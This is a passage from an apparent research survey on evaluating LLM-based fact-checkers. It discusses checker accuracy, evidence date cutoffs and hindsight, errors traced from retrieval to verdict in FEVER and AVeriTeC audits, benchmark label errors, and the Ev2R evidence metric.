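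The AI checker agreed with the final labels on 74% of the claims, with a Macro-F1 of 69. It was better at confirming true claims than at identifying false ones. The published averages imply that it wrongly rejected about 27% of the claims that experts had accepted, and that at most about half of its "false" verdicts matched theirs. A senior fact checker later reviewed over 200 disagreements between the AI checker and the experts, and found that in 60% of them the AI checker was right or the claim was debatable. In one disagreement, an answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

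Wilde and colleagues then used the checker to score four models as of 10 May 2026.

| Model | Claims per answer | Claims judged false | Answers with at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracy test. A checker that wrongly rejects 27% of accurate claims would reject at least a fifth of the claims in almost any text, yet here it rejected fewer than one in twenty. The test claims may have been much harder than typical ones, or the checker may have worked differently in the final run. Wilde and colleagues don't explain the gap, so the test results can't be used to correct the scores in the table.

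The ranking may also be biased, because GPT-5.5 came first by a wide margin and was also part of the checker. A model that checks its own answers may search for the same pages and misread them in the same way. Running the same answers through a checker built on another company's model would show how much this affects the ranking.

### Evidence cutoffs and hindsight

The date of an answer sets the reference time for judging its claims, but it doesn't keep later articles out of the search results. An evidence cutoff excludes them by setting the latest publication date the checker may use. The cutoff is often the same day as the reference time, which can leave a true claim without support. Suppose the Selby derailment injured nine people on Tuesday, but reporters knew of only six that evening. The claim that nine people were injured is true as of Tuesday night, but a midnight cutoff would exclude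 the articles from later in the week that support it.

Whether to use a cutoff therefore depends on the purpose of the check. A reader who wants the truth should have the correction, but a developer testing how well a checker handles fresh news should exclude it, because the checker wouldn't have it in real use.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, built a date cutoff into a search agent trained to check claims. The software removes pages dated after the claim's release, and pages whose date it can't determine, from the search results. It also blocks the agent from opening them directly. OpenFC reached an average accuracy of 70.4% on six test sets, but the published tests always keep the cutoff in place, so they don't show how much it changes the verdicts.

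*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) measured the effect of later evidence. Its opening example is the claim that a laboratory manufactured the virus behind COVID-19. Facebook removed posts making this claim in April 2020 but allowed them again in May 2021, after the available evidence had changed and the laboratory hypothesis had begun to attract serious attention.

AVeriTeC is a set of claims that professional fact-checking organisations have investigated, paired with evidence from the web. Qwen3-14B, an open model, judged 2,513 of these claims twice, once with all the evidence and once with only the evidence that could be dated to before the claim.

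| Claims | Number | Accuracy with earlier evidence only | Accuracy with all evidence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence dated before the claim | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| Some evidence dated before the claim | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| All claims | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

Hindsight explains only part of the overall gain of 6.3 points. In the top row, the cutoff left the model with no evidence, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of having evidence, whatever its date. Lu and Setiawan treat the 3.1 points in the middle row as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the cutoff also removed pages that they couldn't date. On QuanTemp++, a set of claims about numbers, later evidence made almost no difference, because only 4% of the evidence was newer than the claim.

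Missing publication dates make any cutoff hard to apply. Lu and Setiawan found a reliable date for only about 40% of the AVeriTeC evidence. If OpenFC's software finds reliable dates at a similar rate, its rule against undated pages could discard much of the useful evidence along with the articles published after the cutoff.

A cutoff also can't remove what the verifier learned in training. Without any evidence, Qwen3-14B correctly classified 42% of the true AVeriTeC claims, but only 13% after Lu and Setiawan replaced the names of people, places and dates with placeholders. For example, it accepted with certainty the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, but rejected the same sentence with the names and the date hidden. GPT-2-XL, whose training data predate nearly all the claims, showed no such drop. Much of Qwen's apparent skill therefore came from training data that covered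 the outcomes of these stories.

### Filtering out last year's event

OpenFC's cutoff would let the October 2025 article about Berg through, because it only blocks pages that are too new. Bukke, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Multi-Persona Framework for Evidence-Aware Fake News Detection*, address old reports of similar events with a score for dates. Their system, AMPEND-LS, classifies whole news articles as real or fake. It often doesn't know when an article appeared, so it estimates the date of the event from the search results. It takes the median publication date of the retrieved pages and gives each page the score

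s = max(α, 1 − Δ/365),

where Δ is the number of days between the page's date and the median, and α is a minimum score. Undated pages get zero. The system combines this score with how well the page matches the claim and how trustworthy its site is, then keeps the pages with the best totals.

The method works if most of the retrieved pages are about the right event. Suppose a search for the invented Corwen Prize returns nine reports, six from 13 November 2026 and three from the same day in 2025. The median falls in 2026, so the new reports score 1 and the old ones get only the minimum. But if the search returns four new reports and five old ones, the median falls in 2025 and the filter scores reports of the 2025 ceremony higher. This error is most likely in the first hours after an event, when few outlets have reported it.

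A checker given the date a text was written could measure from that date instead, so the mix of search results would not affect the score. That would suit generated news, because a developer can record the date of each answer. A date score still can't separate two similar events in the same week, and it would wrongly penalise an old article that is the best source for a claim about the past.

Bukke and colleagues report no test of the date score alone, so its contribution is unknown. The score is part of an evidence module that also includes word matching, site ratings, image search and facts from databases. Using only this module, the system classified 74% to 80% of the articles correctly on three sets of news, compared with 92% to 96% for the full system.

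## Tracing evidence from the document store to the verdict

Bukke and colleagues measured only the combined result of their evidence module, so their results don't show how much its date score contributed. Any checker judged only by its final accuracy has the same problem, because a wrong verdict can come from the search, the choice of passages or the verifier. Pavlíček and colleagues separated these causes by using claims for which annotators had already marked the evidence and saving the output of every step. They could then see where the marked evidence was lost, or whether it reached the verifier and the verdict was still wrong.

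### The same claims in small and large collections

Their 293 claims consist of 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC. FEVER 2.0 is a successor to FEVER, with claims that people wrote to make automatic checkers fail. The two FEVER samples rely on Wikipedia and contain roughly equal numbers of supported, refuted and "not enough information" claims.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims checked by 50 fact-checking organisations. For each claim, annotators wrote questions, answered them from web pages and explained how the answers lead to a verdict. One of the four verdict labels is for conflicting evidence. Of the 100 claims that Pavlíček and colleagues sampled, 66 are refuted, so a checker that always answered "refuted" would score 66%.

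The verifier was Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters. In the standard setting, the checker ran one search per claim, matching by both words and meaning. A second model then reranked up to 40 results to choose which passages the verifier would see.

Each claim went through this process twice. The first time, the collections held only evidence that annotators had marked: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and a separate store of about three questions and answers for each AVeriTeC claim. The second time, the checker searched 5.4 million Wikipedia pages for the FEVER claims and an archive of web pages for each AVeriTeC claim, 72,768 documents in all.

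The Wikipedia comparison mainly changes how much other text surrounds the evidence, while the AVeriTeC comparison also changes the evidence itself. AVeriTeC's annotators knew the verdict when they wrote their answers, and an answer can state the fact checker's conclusion outright, whereas the verifier has to work it out from an archived page.

### Wrong verdicts with the evidence in view

In the small stores, one search retrieved all the marked evidence for 226 of the 228 claims with marked evidence. The checker still got 62 of the 228 wrong. Two of those errors followed the loss of a passage, four were technical failures, and the other 56 were wrong verdicts on complete evidence. With complete evidence, the final verdict was right for 88% of FEVER claims, 71% of FEVER 2.0 claims and 66% of AVeriTeC claims.

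The most common error was to answer "not enough information" for a claim that annotators had labelled supported or refuted. This happened 34 times, and in 33 of those cases the verifier had the complete evidence. In 15 of the 33, the verifier itself answered "not enough information". In the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which a set of rules then changed to "not enough information".

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the marked sentence, which describes the holiday as honouring those contributions. The verifier concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted and marked the passage as refuting, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. One rule requires a "supported" verdict to have at least one passage that the verifier marked as supporting. There was none, so the program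 changed the verdict to "not enough information".

The rule correctly flagged a problem, but abstaining discarded information that the reply already contained. This happened in five of the 18 cases, and in all five, taking the verdict from the passage markings would have given the correct label.

The other rules check that the evidence covers the whole claim, that a verdict of "conflicting evidence" has passages on both sides, and that a claim about what someone said has evidence of who said it and when. The last rule was the most harmful, overturning ten verdicts, seven of them correct. It is triggered by a list of reporting verbs that includes "states", so it was also applied to a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", where the word is a noun. Across all 293 claims, the rules overturned ten correct verdicts and corrected five wrong ones. On AVeriTeC they lowered accuracy from 71%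 to 65%, just below the score for always answering "refuted".

In an exploratory sorting that Pavlíček and colleagues did with help from the language model Claude, the verifier's own 15 abstentions seemed to reflect a stricter standard of proof than the annotators used. On AVeriTeC, for example, the verifier did not accept a satirical source as proof that a story was false. It also did not reject the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film when given a sentence calling it science fiction. FEVER's annotators labelled that claim refuted, but the guideline about Shakira's nationality in *FEVER* arguably supports the verifier, because a film can belong to two genres.

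The 33 abstentions would do less harm to factual precision than to accuracy, because only seven of them concern claims labelled supported.

Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten verifier models the same passages, and every model, whatever its size, abstained on some of the 215 claims that had a definite label. Abstentions ranged from 17 for the 9B model to 82. They did not check whether the passages were sufficient to judge the claims, so some abstentions may have been justified.

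### What changed in the full collections

Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the checker had to search the full collections.

| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with marked evidence | 66 | 62 | 100 |
| Complete evidence reached the verifier, small stores | 65 | 62 | 99 |
| Complete evidence reached the verifier, full collections | 54 | 55 | 6 |
| Accuracy, small stores | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
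| Accuracy, full collections | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |

The AVeriTeC count of six is not comparable with the 99 beside it. In the small stores, "complete" means that the verifier received all the annotators' answers, while in the full collections it means at least one passage from every page the annotators cited, even if that passage was not the useful one.

The archives are also incomplete, and only 39 of the 99 AVeriTeC claims with cited pages have all of those pages in their archive. Accuracy fell at least as sharply on those 39 claims, from 26 correct verdicts to 13, so missing pages do not explain most of the loss. The search rarely found the pages that were there, and the verifier no longer had the annotators' ready-made answers. The experiment does not show how much each of these two problems contributed.

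The drops on the two Wikipedia sets are within the range of gains that Usmanova and colleagues got from annotated evidence (14 to 22 points), although the models and most of the claims were different.

Searching again recovered little of the loss. In one method, the model assessed after each search whether the evidence was sufficient and what was missing. In another, it wrote up to three questions and followed up on those still unanswered. In a third, it worked as an agent and chose its own searches.

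| Search method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Check for missing evidence | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 2.3–2.7 |
| Written questions | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% | about 4.6 |
| Search agent | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 7.7–10.9 |

Any of these differences could be due to chance. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single search, its accuracy changed by two to five points, even though the verifier received an identical request for 292 of the 293 claims. In a later run with a more stable setup, checking for missing evidence raised accuracy by one to four points. The agent's six-point lead on AVeriTeC might be real, but the agent delivered complete evidence for fewer claims than the single search did. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points lower.

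### Why the Wikipedia loss fell on one label

The fall in accuracy on Wikipedia suggests that the checker could no longer find the evidence. The breakdown by label shows something else.

| Correct verdicts | Small stores | Full Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported or refuted (66 claims) | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, not enough information (34) | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0, supported or refuted (62) | 44 | 45 |
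| FEVER 2.0, not enough information (31) | 25 | 8 |

The verifier received complete evidence for 18 fewer claims in the full collection, but the number of correct verdicts on claims with evidence did not change. It may have used passages that the annotators had not marked, partial evidence, or its own memory. Almost all of the loss was on claims labelled "not enough information".

Those claims were unusually easy to check with the small stores because they have no marked evidence, so nobody had added passages for them. For 39 of the 65 claims, the store held nothing on the subject, and the checker got only one wrong. For the other 26, the store held sentences marked for a closely related claim, and the checker got 15 wrong. Full Wikipedia has pages on the subject of every claim, and with it the errors rose from 16 to 51. Of these, 48 were the definite verdicts mentioned earlier and three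 were technical failures.

The small stores therefore made the checker look better at abstaining than it was. Their artificiality explains part of the 17- and 19-point falls on Wikipedia.

Pages on unrelated subjects are an unlikely cause of the extra definite verdicts. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, by the same team, tested this on 300 AVeriTeC claims. When the verifiers were given only passages written for other claims, they returned a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have come from memory rather than from misreading the passages.

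Pages on the right subject are a more likely cause. The verifier may infer more from them than they state, or they may contain enough information to decide the claim, in which case the label is wrong. There is evidence for both explanations.

Overreading better explains the 15 errors in the small stores. Those stores held only sentences that annotators had marked for other claims, so the checker could not have found evidence that everyone had missed. A sentence marked for a related claim might still settle the one being checked, but annotators normally had the introduction of the subject's page on screen. If all 65 claims had the same error rate as these 26, the total would be about 38 errors. The full collection produced 51, and the other 13 could come from newly found evidence or just from more text on the subject.

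FEVER's labels have gaps. Its designers advised annotators to spend no more than two to three minutes on a claim, and the annotators found 72% of the relevant sentences identified by experts who had no suggested time limit. But many of the missed sentences only repeated evidence already found, and the designers found just four wrong labels when they reviewed 227 examples.

A later check, reported in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), found many more. Volunteers examined evidence that competing systems had submitted for 618 claims. They found 87 claims labelled "not enough information" that the new evidence supported or refuted, and only three mistakes among the definite labels. The sample favoured claims that many systems had got wrong, so the rate for the whole dataset must be much lower. But the 48 verdicts in question are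 also cases where a system disagreed with a label, so this sample is a better guide to them than a random one.

Both causes probably contributed, but their shares are unknown because Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages justified the 48 verdicts. They also do not say how many of those verdicts were "supported", the only ones that would raise factual precision.

### Labels that make verifiers look worse

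Wrong labels matter more as verifiers improve. Suppose a verifier with two possible verdicts is wrong on 5% of claims, and 7% of the labels are wrong, independently of the verifier's mistakes. The two will disagree on

0.05 × 0.93 + 0.95 × 0.07 = 11.3%

of claims. The apparent error rate is more than double the true one, and the verifier is right in nearly three fifths of the disagreements.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such cases in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Each example pairs a document with a statement, so the models did not have to retrieve anything. Four language models judged every example. When a model disagreed with the label and an automatic review found its reasoning sound, people examined the case.

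| Finding | Examples | Share of those examined |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| Wrong label | 117 | 34% |
| Clear model error | 68 | 20% |

The automatic review had already removed cases where the model reasoned badly, so the 20% does not mean that only a fifth of all apparent errors are real. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their overall rate of 16% ambiguous or wrong labels to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and balanced the examples.

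Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised the scores of nine other models by 8 to 13 points. It also moved MiniCheck, a small specialised verifier, from second place to fifth. The procedure may favour models that reason like the four reviewing models, because people corrected a label only if one of those four had flagged it.

Some examples are ambiguous because it is unclear whether the document and the statement refer to the same person or club. The largest category, 38% of the ambiguous examples, covers documents with incomplete or indirect information, such as one that omits a person's full name when the statement gives it. In another example, the verifier has to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Two careful annotators can therefore disagree about whether a page is about the right person or club, even when the checker has found the best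 page available.

Examining one example took about four minutes. At that pace, one person could read the passages behind the 48 disputed Wikipedia verdicts in a little over three hours.

### Scoring the evidence itself

In the FEVER competition, a system earned credit for a correct "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if it also returned a complete set of sentences marked as evidence. The winner gave the right verdict for 68.2% of claims and scored 64.2% under this rule.

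Exact matching works poorly on the web, where many pages can settle the same claim. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, compare the content of the evidence instead. A language model splits the retrieved evidence and the annotators' evidence into separate facts. Precision is the share of retrieved facts that the annotators' evidence supports, and recall is the share of the annotators' facts that the retrieved evidence supports. The final score is

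Ev2R = ½ F1 + ½ q,

where F1 combines the precision and recall, and q is the probability that a trained classifier gives to the correct label after reading the retrieved evidence.

The q term accounts for evidence that differs from the annotators' but leads to the same verdict. For example, one claim is that Nigeria is the fifth-largest recipient of money sent home by people living abroad. Nigeria is seventh in the annotators' evidence and sixth in the retrieved evidence, so both refute the claim.

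Ev2R agrees with human judgement better than measures of word overlap do. On 278 rated samples from AVeriTeC, its GPT-4o version had a correlation of 0.50 with ratings of whether the evidence led to the right verdict, compared with 0.15 for METEOR, a word-overlap measure. A correlation of 0.50 is useful for comparing systems, but too weak to decide whether the evidence for a single claim was adequate.

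Recall is more useful than precision for tracing missing evidence. When Akhtar and colleagues removed a large part of the evidence, recall fell by about 60% and precision by 21%. When they added irrelevant text, recall fell by only 2% and precision by 29%. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), that year's AVeriTeC competition adopted Ev2R recall and counted a correct verdict only if the evidence scored above a threshold. Ev2R recall could also replace the two incompatible AVeriTeC counts in the audit by Pavlíček and colleagues, because it can compare page text with the annotators' answers.

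Ev2R does not check whose page the evidence came from. Suppose Daniel Moss the engineer and Daniel Moss the footballer both grew up in Leeds, and the checker uses the footballer's page to support the claim that the engineer grew up there. The retrieved sentence could match the annotators' sentence word for word and receive the full score. The q term does not catch this kind of error either. If no facts match but the classifier is 90% sure of the correct label, the score is 0.45, whether the evidence is a sound alternative or describes someone else. A test for source-selection errors therefore needs to record which document the evidence came from, as well as what it says.

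### A recipe for locating the error

These studies suggest a procedure that a developer could apply to any checker:

1. Fix the claims, the verifier and the amount of text it may read, and run at least one setting twice to measure chance variation.
2. Check every claim once with annotated evidence and once with the evidence the checker retrieves.
3. Record whether the right document was in the collection, whether the search found it, whether the deciding passage reached the verifier, and what the verdict was before and after any rules.
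4. Report each result as a share of the claims that passed the previous step.
5. Report claims labelled "not enough information" separately, once with unrelated passages and once with passages on the right subject.
6. Have people read a sample of the disagreements without seeing which verdict came from the checker.

Annotated evidence for the fifth step is scarce because FEVER provides none for such claims. Aly and colleagues required it in FEVEROUS, so those claims can be traced too.

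The published counts for the full collections allow most of the fourth step.

| Complete reference evidence was | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC, whole pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 66 of 66 | 62 of 62 | 39 of 99 |
| Then found by the search | 54 of 66 (82%) | 57 of 62 (92%) | 9 of 39 (23%) |
| Then passed to the verifier | 54 of 54 (100%) | 55 of 57 (96%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |

On Wikipedia, the search lost evidence for 17 claims and passage selection lost it for two more, so a developer should improve the search first. For AVeriTeC, the developer should start by fixing the archive.

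Verdicts need two rates. If s is the share of claims whose complete evidence reaches the verifier, c the accuracy on those claims and w the accuracy on the rest, then

accuracy = sc + (1 − s)w.

For the 227 claims in the table, s is 51%. The published error counts put c between 81% and 83% and w between 38% and 39%, which gives an overall accuracy of 60%. A checker can evidently reach the right verdict without the reference evidence, so counting every retrieval failure as a wrong verdict would overstate the damage. The gap between c and w does not show how much accuracy would improve with better retrieval, because most claims without complete evidence come from AVeriTeC, which is harder in other ways. Only the paired comparison in the second step holds the claims constant.

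The audit was narrow. One 9B model did all the searching and judging in the main comparison, and the developers had already used the 293 claims while building the system. The collections were closed, so the audit didn't test the checker on newly published pages. FEVER's claims average about nine words and make sense on their own.

No one has yet traced a whole generated text in this way. For the paragraph about Ines Varga, annotators would also have to record which Daniel Moss each claim refers to and what date it applies to. They would need the original paragraph to do this, because a claim that has lost its year, such as "The Corwen Prize ceremony took place in Cardiff", does not indicate which ceremony's report is the right document.
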